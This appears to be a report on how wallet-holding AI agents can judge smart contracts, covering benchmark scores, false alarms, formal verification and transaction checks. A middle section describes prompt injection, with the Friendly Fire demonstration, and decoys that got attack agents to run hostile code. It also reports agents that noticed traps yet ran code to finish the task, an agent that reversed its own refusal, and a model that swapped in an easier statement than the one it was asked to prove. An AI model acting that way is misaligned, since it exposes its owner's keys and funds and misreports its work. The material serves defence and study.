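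The skills helped other models much less, mainly because those models rarely opened them. Claude Opus 4.8 found 64 flaws with the skills available, up from 62, but never opened a skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened almost none and found two or three fewer flaws. A difference of two or three flaws between runs is therefore probably noise. GPT-5.5, which used skills in all 40 audits, found 18 more flaws.

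Even these results are out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model is modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. The card's cybersecurity tests cover browsers and other conventional software, not smart contracts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An agent using one of these models would probably do better than any in the studies above.

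However, an agent's owner may not have access to those abilities. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners. In the public version, Claude Fable 5, safeguards route many cybersecurity tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so it does about as well as that older model on those tasks. Park and Gleason found that their agent sometimes refused to look for an exploit. If a model refuses to search, the agent has learned nothing about the contract and should not treat the absence of warnings as evidence that the contract is safe.

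### False alarms that nobody counted

EVMbench's detection score measures recall, so it does not penalize an agent for reporting problems that do not exist. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed.

Agents report many problems that match no listed flaw. Gao and colleagues counted how many of each agent's reported problems matched one. For the four agents running their strongest models, the share ranged from 12% to 33%. GPT-5.5 with skills had the highest share, with 97 matches among 293 reported problems. The other 196 amount to about five per project. Some of these unmatched problems may be real, and a match does not prove that a finding is correct, as OpenZeppelin's four examples show.

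The benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would clear a safe contract, because every project in it has at least one listed flaw. Suppose an agent flags 81% of unsafe contracts, roughly GPT-5.5's best score, and checks 1,000 contracts, of which 50 are unsafe. It clears about 10 of the unsafe ones. If it also clears 80% of the safe ones, 1.2% of the cleared contracts are unsafe, compared with 5% of all the contracts. If it has the same recall but finds fault with so much code that it clears only 10% of the safe ones, 9% of the cleared contracts are unsafe, so a cleared contract is more likely to be unsafe than one chosen at random.

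The patching results in CyberChainBench show how misleading a score can be when it counts only one kind of error. Huang and colleagues required a patch to stop the original attack and let earlier legitimate transactions go through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, far more than any other model's, but only 1.1% passed both tests. Most of Gemini's patches made the contract unusable for everyone.

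### What a failed search proves

A working exploit is much stronger evidence than a written warning. Execution is deterministic, so anyone can replay the transactions and confirm that the contract can be robbed, without trusting the agent or following its reasoning. Failing to find an exploit doesn't show that a contract can't be robbed, because that would require ruling out every possible sequence of transactions, and a search tries only some of them.

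Xiao and colleagues scanned 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other GPT-5, searched each contract once, and each agent found two new exploitable flaws. Four days after the discovery, an attacker exploited one of them and took about $1,000. But the scan revealed little about whether the other contracts were safe, because a search can fail either when there is nothing to exploit or when the flaw is too hard for the agent to exploit.

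How much a failed search should reassure a caller depends on how often the agent succeeds when a contract is exploitable. A properly tested exploit, unlike a written report, is almost never a false alarm, so nearly all safe contracts pass. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts are exploitable and the agent succeeds on 65% of those, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on recent thefts with eight tries each. About 18 of the roughly 968 contracts that pass would be exploitable, or 1.8%. If half of the 1,000 were exploitable, that share would be 26%. If the agent succeeds as rarely as those in the BlockSec study, a failed search barely changes the probability that a contract is exploitable.

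Agents tend to miss the same flaws, which limits the benefit of running more of them. Eight combinations of model and settings tried to identify the flaws behind the 22 recent thefts, with success rates between 30% and 65%. All eight missed the flaw in 4 of the 22 cases, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened in only about 1 case in 300. Four of the eight combinations were the same model at different effort settings, which probably explains some of the overlap.

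An agent also shouldn't ignore a warning because it can't produce an exploit. In the BlockSec study, an agent that refused only after a successful attack would have refused none of the 22 contracts, even those whose flaw it had correctly identified. Unlike a thief, who needs the exploit to work, a caller may have enough reason to refuse once it knows where the danger is. But if the agent refuses after every warning, false alarms will make it reject safe code.

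Even a working exploit may not mean that the planned call is unsafe, so the agent still has to work out whose money is at risk. One of the new flaws that Xiao and colleagues found let a stranger withdraw trading fees meant for token creators. The creators could lose money to that flaw, but someone making a single purchase would not.

The opposite mistake, judging an unsafe contract to be safe, could cost the caller more. Exploit tests measure whether an agent can take money from a contract, but a caller needs to know whether the contract, or someone who controls it, can take the caller's money. For example, a token that lets people buy but not sell may contain nothing an outside attacker could steal. An agent searching it for a profitable exploit would then report the same result as for a safe contract.

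## When the code is meant to deceive the agent reading it

Someone who writes a trap contract can study the agent that will review it, and also writes much of what that agent reads, including function names and documentation. A detector's average score on accidental bugs is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will detect deliberate traps.

### An author who has studied the reviewer

A tool's average miss rate can understate how often it misses planted flaws, because an attacker can choose the kind it misses most. In Abdelaziz and colleagues' test, Slither missed almost no reentrancy flaws but 49% of those that let anyone destroy a contract, for an average of about 25%. Honest programmers make both kinds of mistake, but someone trying to get a flaw past Slither would choose the second, so an agent checking that person's code should expect a miss rate near 49%.

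The author can also keep trying. Take the check from the earlier example, which flags 90% of unsafe contracts and clears 90% of safe ones. Suppose an author writes several versions of a trap, runs the check on each in private, and publishes one that passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of 22 versions passes is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

If attackers did this with all 50 unsafe contracts, the check would clear about 45 of them, along with 855 safe ones. Unsafe contracts would then make up 45 of the 900 cleared, or 5%, the same share as before the check. A clean verdict would therefore give the agent no evidence that a contract is safe, even though the check would still score 90% recall on a standard test.

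Real versions of a trap would not be independent. If they all share the feature that the check detects, more attempts won't help the trap's author. But an author who learns from each rejection may need far fewer than 22 attempts. The agent's owner can make this harder by keeping the choice of model and settings private, though this protection is limited because there are only a few leading models and a deception built for one may work on the others.

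Another weakness of language models is that they treat a code author's explanations as evidence. Names alone can change a model's verdict. In *ALIBI* (July 2026), Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that an attacker could get model-based detectors to drop more than 90% of the flaws they had found in unaltered code.

### Friendly Fire

An agent that reviews code with tools can not only misjudge the code but also run an attacker's program. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration of this called Friendly Fire. They added hostile material to a copy of a real open-source library and asked two coding agents to test the library's security. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. With all four models, the agent ran the attacker's program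 on the computer where it was working.

Both agents ran in their standard configuration, in a mode that lets them work for long periods without supervision. In this mode, an AI classifier decides which commands can run immediately and which need a person's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI offer this mode as a safer alternative to letting the agent run any command. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, the program could run without any warning or request for approval.

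Khlaaf and Milanov used prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as instructions. Agents resist some of these attempts. Earlier in 2026, the maintainer of a testing tool added an instruction telling AI agents to delete work. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

Khlaaf and Milanov showed that the attack is possible and found it consistent when they repeated it "numerous times", but they published no success rate. They used only one library, and they stopped once their program had run, without trying to break out of a sandbox (an environment meant to confine a program). They built the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked on the other three models without changes, so an agent's owner can't rely on keeping the model secret.

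In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that certain files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 recognised that a program did not match its supposed source code, but both models ran the code anyway. A smart contract with the kind of mismatch Opus 4.8 noticed would fail source verification.

### Whether a better model would help

Khlaaf and Milanov believe that these flaws "cannot be remediated at the model level". A language model receives both its user's request and the material under review as text, and they argue that its design gives it no reliable way to separate instructions from data. AI Now therefore advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also considers human approval an insufficient safeguard, because people who must answer many approval requests tend to stop examining them.

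AI Now told both companies about the attack, although their policies for reporting security flaws did not cover it. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment when ITPro published its article.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, which was not involved in the research, agrees that training cannot remove the problem but draws a different conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames the practice of letting one process read untrusted data, run commands and access sensitive systems with only a classifier as protection. Separating these powers would let people keep using AI for security reviews.

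Training seems to make some attacks harder. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an email assistant reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of security rules. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the assistant never revealed the secret.

But an agent reviewing code has a harder job than that assistant. The assistant could follow a simple rule never to run code or reveal passwords because of an email, while a reviewer has to use the author's material to understand what a program is for. The assistant was also told not to reply, so attackers learned little from their failures. After about 500 emails, it noted that the volume suggested an organised exercise, a clue that a reviewer wouldn't get from a thief who publishes a single contract.

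In Friendly Fire, one unchanged attack defeated four models from two companies, which is good evidence that their training had not solved the problem. This doesn't rule out a future model that could resist such attacks. Mahammadli's remedy makes sense for an agent with a wallet whichever side is right about future models, because the agent's owner has to choose a design now.

### Attack agents that ran their targets' code

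Hostile code can also run without any instructions aimed at the model. NVIDIA researchers describe a case in which the coding agent Cursor blocked a direct attempt to inject a command, then installed a malicious package that ran its hidden code during installation. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, an earlier study from 2025, presented 15 techniques for defending computers against AI attackers. Most did not rely on prompt injection, and the researchers also got an attacking agent to run untrusted code.

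The most detailed recent tests involve ARTEX, an open-source agent for penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses). It appeared in July 2026, and criminals soon adopted it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names several hacking groups that have used it, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon. Like an agent examining a trap contract, ARTEX has to handle files written by people who want it to fail.

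In November 2026, the security company NebuSec pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at decoy systems built to catch intruders. It tested two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, three times each on six decoys. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that NebuSec got its code to run in 33 of the 36 trials, once within 27 seconds. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) explains that a trial counted as a success only if code NebuSec wrote after the session began completed four separate tasks, so a brief connection back to NebuSec was not enough.

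The same agents resisted direct instructions. NebuSec planted eight in the decoys, and the agent downloaded seven but carried out none. When attacks succeeded, the hostile code ran as part of ordinary work, sometimes because an everyday tool ran code inside a file the agent had only meant to open. An agent trained to ignore suspicious instructions would still be exposed to this. NebuSec reports that in other trials the agent recognised the risk but ran the code anyway to get the reward.

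NebuSec then built a seventh decoy using what it had learned from the first 36 trials, as an adaptive author would, and it succeeded in all eight trials. Eight trials are too few to show that the new decoy was better, because a decoy that worked 69% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about once in 20.

Another security company, Baldur Security, tested ARTEX with the model GLM-5.3. The agent correctly judged a script unsafe and refused to run it, but reversed its decision later in the same session and ran it. Baldur documented only one run, so the test doesn't show how often agents reverse a refusal.

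Once NebuSec's code was running, it could reach the operator's passwords and keys, because ARTEX kept them in the same container (an isolated software environment) where the agent ran its commands. Neither company showed a way to escape the container to the host computer, but an attacker who already had the keys might not need to.

### A file the agent cannot read

a16z crypto, the investment firm behind the earlier exploit experiment, tested how agents treat a program they cannot read. As Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026) reports, agents ran an untrusted program in under 10% of trials when its contents were legible. When the researchers scrambled the program so that the agents could not make sense of it, the rate rose to nearly 100%. There were about 100 trials, in an isolated lab, on models that included DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

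A cautious reviewer would do the opposite, since making a program unreadable removes evidence about it without making it safer. The researchers blame training that rewards models for completing tasks, which can teach them to take shortcuts when they are blocked. A model that can read the program may find a specific reason to stop. If the program is unreadable, the model finds no such reason, and running it looks like the only way to continue.

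These rates may not carry over to other agents. The Flash models are built to be cheap, and DeepSeek's reportedly have no working safeguards against requests presented as penetration tests. The scaffold also matters. ARTEX keeps its agents working towards a target, and a review of its code by Café Security Research found that it skips the step where a person would approve an action. A wallet agent whose instructions treat refusal as a good outcome might be much more careful. NebuSec also chose its own decoys and gave its two models different tasks, so its results can't show which model was safer or how often such decoys would work on real attackers.

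There is less reason to think that expensive models are immune. GPT-5.6 was one of the two models in NebuSec's test, and the Friendly Fire agents ran on some of the best models then on sale, with a classifier checking their commands. None of these tests covered Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Unknown code also runs outside laboratories. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who looked at guidance that companies publish for AI agents on their websites. On 120 sites, the guidance pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody controlled. The researchers took over a handful of these and put up packages that would contact their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. The experiment shows that such packages do get run, but the rate is unknown because nobody knows how many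 agents saw the guidance and ignored it.

### Noticing a trap and going ahead

Several of these agents recognised a danger and proceeded anyway. In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai measured this gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it. They gave 21 models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files and web server logs. Some contained real weaknesses, some bait, and some neither. Each model had to mark the lines it would attack and the lines it thought were traps. The researchers compared the answers with those of 47 human security testers from an earlier study.

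The company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports that the models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided the trap only 20% of the time. Models that recognised traps more often were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98% of the traps and attacked 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and attacked 68%.

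The models also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the humans. That doesn't necessarily make them better attackers, because they chose bait at almost the same rate as real weaknesses. If the two rates are comparable, the models' decisions to attack hardly distinguished real weaknesses from bait, even when their reasoning did.

The test probably exaggerates how reckless a wallet agent would be. The models were playing attackers and lost nothing by marking a line, so they might reasonably try a target that was probably fake. A wallet agent could lose money by calling code that is probably a trap. hrbrmstr (2026) also points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered once, from a fixed prompt, without tools or memory. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 showed a similar gap in Friendly Fire, where they had tools and ran the program.

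Instructions can change this behaviour. hrbrmstr describes a study by the security company Tracebit in which attacking agents succeeded much less often after being told that decoys might be present. *Rouxii* (2026) found a large effect in the other direction, with the same models' results rising from 19% to 97% when they were prompted to reason about deception. The studies disagree about whether a warning helps an attacker, but both suggest that prompting strongly affects how a model behaves towards decoys. A warning is easy to add to a wallet agent's prompt, but a dishonest code author can plan for it.

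A more dependable fix is to have an ordinary program block the call whenever the model flags a possible trap, for example by ticking a box on a form. With Opus 4.8, this rule might have stopped nearly all of the attacks on bait. It would have made little difference with Llama 4 Maverick, which rarely recognised a trap. The rule would also block harmless code that a model flags by mistake, and *Hacking the Hackers* doesn't report how often that happens.

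### Handling a stranger's code

An agent should inspect code without executing it whenever it can. This is fairly easy for a smart contract, because the agent can read the bytecode and any verified source as plain text. It doesn't need to install the developer's packages or run the project's scripts, which could act on the agent's computer. The agent should be just as careful with the tools it uses to open files, since some of NebuSec's code ran when an agent only meant to look at something.

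Testing a contract on a private copy of the blockchain executes it, but the risk is smaller because Ethereum's virtual machine, the software that runs contracts, gives them no access to the computer's files or keys. If the agent has to run anything else from the contract's author, David recommends a disposable sandbox for each task, with no secrets inside and limited network access. Khlaaf and Milanov warn that sandboxes can have flaws too, and cite two in Claude Code's sandbox. Keeping secrets out therefore matters even if the sandbox seems secure.

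The part of the agent that reads a stranger's code should also have no access to the wallet's key. It can record its findings on a short form with fixed choices, such as whether the owner can stop sales, and send the form to a separate part that prepares the transaction. If it could send free text, it might pass along the code author's instructions with its findings. AI Now warns about this risk in programs that act on an agent's output without cleaning it first.

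Separation protects the key, but a deceived reader can still mark the code as safe, and the agent may then lose whatever it pays or approves in that one call. A second reader that sees only the decompiled bytecode, without the author's comments and variable names, offers some protection. If the two readers disagree about where the money goes, the agent has a good reason to stop.

An agent should also treat unreadable code as a reason to refuse. Suppose an agent checks source code well but accepts contracts that have no published source. Of 1,000 contracts, 50 are unsafe and 400 have no published source, which is about the proportion Xiao and colleagues found among traded tokens. Thieves who know the agent's habits will withhold their source, so all 50 unsafe contracts will be among the 400, where they make up 12.5%. If the agent refuses all 400, a thief has to publish source code that the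 agent can check.

In this example, refusing would also mean turning down 350 of the 950 safe contracts, or 37%. Some of these can be accepted if the agent manages to decompile the bytecode and trace what the planned call does with the agent's money. The agent should also refuse a contract whose author has made the published source so tangled that it can't follow the payment, however good the reward appears to be.

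## What a formal proof can and cannot guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code satisfies a stated property in every case that a model of the code covers. An agent that scans a contract or tries to steal its funds learns only about the faults it looked for. A proof also covers inputs nobody tried, including any a dishonest author was counting on, but only for the stated property. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, in Ethereum's documentation, describes the goal as proving that a contract's logic meets a predefined specification, so someone has to write that specification first.

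### Asking for a counterexample

Verification starts with a property, such as "only a token's owner can move it". A tool translates the code into logic, turning each input and stored value into an unknown and each instruction into a formula that links the values before and after it. Runtime Verification's *Formal Verification 101 for Blockchain Systems and Smart Contracts* explains that using unknowns lets a finite number of steps cover an infinite number of test cases. The tool then adds the negation of the property and gives all the formulas to a solver, the kind of program that Mythril uses to find inputs that trigger a fault.

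If some set of values satisfies every formula, the solver returns those values as a counterexample, a specific case where the code breaks the property. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds in every case. The solver may also run out of time before determining whether the property holds.

### A token whose balances must add up

A token contract records each account's balance and, separately, the total supply. The balances should always sum to the total supply. Daejun Park, in *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How*, proves this for a simplified token. Its transfer function works like this:

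1. Stop if the sender's balance is smaller than the amount.
2. Subtract the amount from the sender's balance.
3. Look up the receiver's balance and add the amount to it.

Let *S* be the sum of all balances and *a* the amount. If the sender and receiver are different accounts, the new sum is *S* − *a* + *a* = *S*. If they are the same account, step 2 lowers its balance by *a*, and step 3 looks up the lowered balance and adds *a* back. The total supply doesn't change either way, so the solver finds no counterexample. The token's other two functions, which create and destroy tokens, each change one balance and the total supply by the same amount. Since the property holds for a new token with no balances, and no function can break it, it holds after any number of calls.

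Now suppose a programmer moves both lookups to the start:

1. Look up both balances, and stop if the sender's is smaller than the amount.
2. Set the sender's balance to its old value minus the amount.
3. Set the receiver's balance to its old value plus the amount.

This still works between different accounts, so ordinary tests would probably pass. But a solver would return a counterexample in which account A sends 3 tokens to itself:

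| | Balance of A | Total supply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the transfer | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After step 3 | 8 | 5 |

Step 3 overwrites the result of step 2, and A gains 3 tokens from nowhere.

In practice, sums over an unlimited number of accounts are hard for solvers to handle. Park notes that solvers may need a ghost variable, an extra value that exists only for the proof. Here it could be a running total of the balances, updated whenever one changes. In the faulty transfer, the running total starts at 5, falls by 3, then rises by 6 as A's balance goes from 2 to 8. It ends at 8, while the total supply is still 5.

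Park instead used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write the proof. The main part took about 60 lines. But to keep the model simple, Park left out approvals, so anyone in the model can move anyone else's tokens. The balances still add up after every such transfer. A contract that lets its author take every holder's tokens could therefore come with a valid proof that its balances add up.

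Park then tried to prove a property closer to a depositor's interests. A vault issues shares for the tokens it accepts, and no user's action should lower the value of a share. Claude failed to prove this and returned a counterexample. Someone deposits 7 tokens, the vault earns 1, and the depositor withdraws 7. Because of rounding, the withdrawal uses up all the shares but leaves 1 token behind. The next depositor gets one share per token, under a rule meant only for brand-new vaults, and the share price drops. After Park changed the formula, Claude proved the property in about 150 lines. Balancer's attacker also used rounding to distort the price of a pool share, so trying to prove a similar property might have shown Balancer's auditors that the rounding mattered.

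### What the contract tools prove

Five well-known tools for contracts differ in who supplies the property and in what they take for granted.

| Tool | What it tries to prove | What a proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Securify | That bytecode meets each of a list of security properties, such as changing no stored values after an external call | That the list includes the danger the caller faces |
| VerX | The user's rules about sequences of transactions | That outside contracts can't change the result by calling back |
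| SMTChecker | The assertions in Solidity source code, and the absence of faults such as overflow | That the source's stated requirements hold and the compiler translates it correctly |
| Certora Prover | The user's rules, for every input and starting state that they allow | The user's description of outside contracts and, often, a limit on how many times loops repeat |
| Halmos | A developer's tests, for all inputs instead of a few | The starting state that the test sets up, and a limit on how many times loops repeat |

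*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Securify and VerX as proving properties for all executions of a contract. Securify can prove that a contract satisfies or violates a property, and leaves the remaining cases undecided. VerX accepts custom rules. *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy*, by some of VerX's developers (Dimitrov, Permenev and colleagues), gives the example that the sum of deposits must never exceed the contract's balance.

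The SMTChecker is part of the Solidity compiler, so an agent with verified source can run it easily, but many of the properties it checks are assertions that the contract's author wrote. If the author wrote very few, the tool has very little to disprove, and the agent would have to add its own assertions. Park's Halmos has a similar limitation, because somebody must write the tests. If the user limits loops to two iterations, a passing test also doesn't show what happens on the third.

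Of the five, Securify is the easiest to use on an unfamiliar contract because the properties it checks are built in. But like a scanner, it checks a fixed list, which won't include every power that a dishonest owner might abuse.

### What no procedure can decide

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. So if a contract can be any program, an agent cannot have a checker that always answers correctly whether the contract is safe.

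To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever pays a thief. Take any program that makes no payments, and add an instruction at the end that pays the thief. The new program pays the thief exactly when the original one finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

Gas forces every Ethereum transaction to stop eventually, so in principle a checker could try every case for a single call. But one token amount can take 2²⁵⁶ values, a number with 78 digits, so trying them all is impossible in practice.

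The theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, so it is still possible to prove things about particular ones. A competent programmer usually has a reason to believe the code works, and that reason is often short, as it was for the token transfer. A checker can also return "unknown". An agent that refuses to call a contract when this happens will reject some safe contracts, but it won't accept an unsafe one just because the author made it hard to analyse.

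### Code that comes with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper by the computer scientist George Necula, proposed a way to check a stranger's program before running it. The caller publishes a safety rule, and the program's author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The caller's own software works out from the program which logical statement must be true for it to obey the rule, then checks that the proof establishes that statement.

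Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Finding the proof is the job of the program's author, who ought to know why the program is safe.

The caller doesn't need to trust the program's author, because the check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or explanations. If the author changes the program after proving it safe, the caller's software derives a new statement to be proved. The caller rejects the changed program unless the old proof also proves the new statement, in which case the program still obeys the rule. Repeated attempts don't help a dishonest author, because a correct proof checker rejects every version that breaks the rule.

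The caller still has to trust the rule, the translation into logic and the checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that the checker is safe to trust because it is a small program that people have verified. It doesn't matter whether a language model wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

Proof-carrying contracts are rare. Ethereum runs bytecode with or without a proof, so an author gains little by supplying one unless callers insist on it, and callers have no common safety rule that they could ask authors to prove. A contract that relies on other contracts also needs proofs or assumptions about them. Until recently, proofs were also too expensive for most authors.

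Verity comes close to Necula's idea by letting developers write a contract in Lean, prove properties of it and compile it to bytecode. Its maker reports 431 proved theorems, but HN Showcase, a site that reviews new software projects, found no evidence that anyone had deployed real contracts with it.

### Property, assumptions and version

How far anyone can rely on a proof depends on which property it establishes, what it assumes and which version of the code it covers. Ghosh takes this rule from two 2026 essays, one by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and one by the audit firm Sherlock. Sherlock's *What is Formal Verification?* also warns that proofs, which rule out specific vulnerabilities within defined parameters, do not replace other kinds of audit.

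The property being proved may leave out what matters. Ethernal, which makes software for browsing blockchains, gives the example of a contract that passed Certora's prover but lost money when an attacker used a flash loan to manipulate a price. The specification had no rule against reading prices during such manipulation, so the prover did not check for it. Ethernal also blames the $197 million theft from Euler Finance, a lending protocol, on a missing business rule that was not in the documentation. A verifier who worked only from Euler's documents would have had no reason to include that rule in the specification.

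Even when a proof covers the right property, the software can fail if an assumption is wrong or some of the code is unverified. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) gives an example of each. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, sometimes produced a number too large for the processor's instruction, because its developers had assumed that another program would catch such numbers. Some verified cryptography software gave different results on different machines. Its developers had not finished verifying the code for one type of processor.

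Runtime Verification says KelpDAO had passed an audit before the April theft, and blames the theft on assumptions that nobody had examined. Every protocol relies on assumptions, such as who controls the keys and how outside infrastructure will behave. An audit isn't a proof, but a proof about Kelp's contracts could easily have assumed that the infrastructure would behave correctly, in which case the theft wouldn't have contradicted the proof.

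A proof also depends on the model matching the code. Park's proof covers a token written in Lean, not any contract's bytecode. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, likewise first proved a property of a model of its balance checks. It later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model.

If a contract is called through a proxy, a proof about its bytecode no longer applies to those calls once an administrator points the proxy at new code. An agent that relies on a published proof therefore has to check that the proved bytecode matches the code its call will reach, and to know who could replace that code before the call executes.

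Buterin objects more broadly that no proof can compare a program with what people intend, because nobody can write human intentions down completely. People can at best express the same intention in several ways, such as code, tests and properties, and check that they agree. This helps an honest developer catch mistakes, but it helps a caller much less if the same stranger wrote all three, since a trap contract does exactly what its author intended.

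### Cheaper proofs

Proofs used to take far more work than most projects could manage. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Experts spent years on its specification and proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries. Each proof shows that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

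The project saved a lot of effort by reusing existing fuzz tests, which fed generated data to the libraries and checked for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed.

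Nobody had to work out what each library was for, because a crash is a fault in any of them. Proving that an unfamiliar contract never crashes would do little to protect someone calling it, because a failed call costs the caller only the fee, and a theft can happen without an error.

More specific properties still need human guidance. *AlphaProof Code* (2026), by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google, describes proving security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. A person guided the agent that wrote the specification, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that a reader has to trust. Those lines are 1/250 as much to read as the proof, but still far more than the few that define Park's token.

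Even if proofs become cheaper, they may still be too expensive for some software. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* argues that for most software, proving correctness still costs more than accepting the uncertainty. Nethermind builds machine-checked proofs, so it has little reason to understate their value.

### Who writes the property

An agent with a few seconds to decide whether to call a new contract can't ask an expert to write a specification. It could ask a language model, but models are much better at writing statements that a proof checker accepts than at writing the right statements.

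Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics. Researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model translated the claim into Lean but restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim never applies, and Lean accepts a proof of it. A property of a contract can likewise be true only because the situations it covers never arise.

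In one study, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. 89.5% of them compiled, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. In another test, models' descriptions of real distributed systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code. Asking a second model to check the work helps only partly. In a study of the programming language Rust, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. None of these figures comes from contracts, where error rates may be quite different.

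Some of these errors are accidental, and others look more like shortcuts. Buterin found that a small model called Leanstral once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports no such behaviour from Claude Opus, but does report mistakes in the definitions the proofs relied on. In one kind of mistake, Claude confused "for every A there is a B" with "there is a single B that works for every A". Succinct recommends that people write the definitions and leave only the proofs to the model.

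Testing can expose some bad properties quickly. Feng and Sergey (2026), on the blog *Proofs and Intuitions*, checked specifications from leading benchmarks against many generated examples and found that 10% were too weak. An agent could also keep a set of deliberately broken contracts and discard any property that one of them satisfies. The rule that balances must add up would fail this test if the set included a token whose owner can take anyone's balance.

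Proving even a good property may take too long. Buterin suggests letting a model work on a proof for several hours. But an agent can check a finished proof much faster than it can find one, and many contracts are copies of others. If someone proved a property of a popular exchange contract, many agents could reuse the proof for its copies, as long as the proof covered any owner and any settings.

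The writer also has to know what the contract is supposed to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. An agent depositing money needs to know some of those rules, such as how much it can later withdraw and when.

For a single swap, the agent needs to know much less about the exchange, because the agent's owner can state the property in terms of the agent's wallet. The call must take no more than 100 DAI and the gas fee, deliver at least the agreed amount of ether, and leave no token approval in place. A person can write this rule once, before the agent encounters any contract, and the agent can fill in the amounts for each trade.

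Proving that every call to an exchange obeys such a rule would still be difficult, and the proof would fail for many honest exchanges. For example, an administrator may be able to change the exchange's logic, or the price may move before the trade. A proof could assume that neither happens, but a thief would then try to cause one of them. It is easier to have a solver check one proposed transaction and have the wallet cancel that transaction if the result breaks the rule.

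## Checking the transaction as well as the code

Before making a call, an agent can check what the transaction will do to its wallet, which is a narrower question than whether the contract is safe. This check can catch an agent sending the right payment to the wrong person, a mistake that reading the contract would not reveal.

### Three checks before signing

The simplest check is an allowlist, a list of the contracts, functions and recipients that the agent may use. It checks only a transaction's destination and requested action, so persuasive text from a stranger can't affect it. But it rejects every unfamiliar exchange, even legitimate ones. It also keeps accepting a listed contract after an administrator has replaced the code it runs.

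A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and shows the effects. It works without source code, and if a fake exchange keeps nearly all the money, the simulation shows the loss whatever the functions are named. However, it covers only the calls the agent simulates. If a token lets people buy but not sell, a simulated purchase looks normal, so the simulator in *Why Trick Me* (2023) tries selling as well as buying. The agent should simulate both from its own address, because a token can let some addresses sell and not others, as the Squid Game token did for its developer. Even if both succeed, the owner may block sales the next day.

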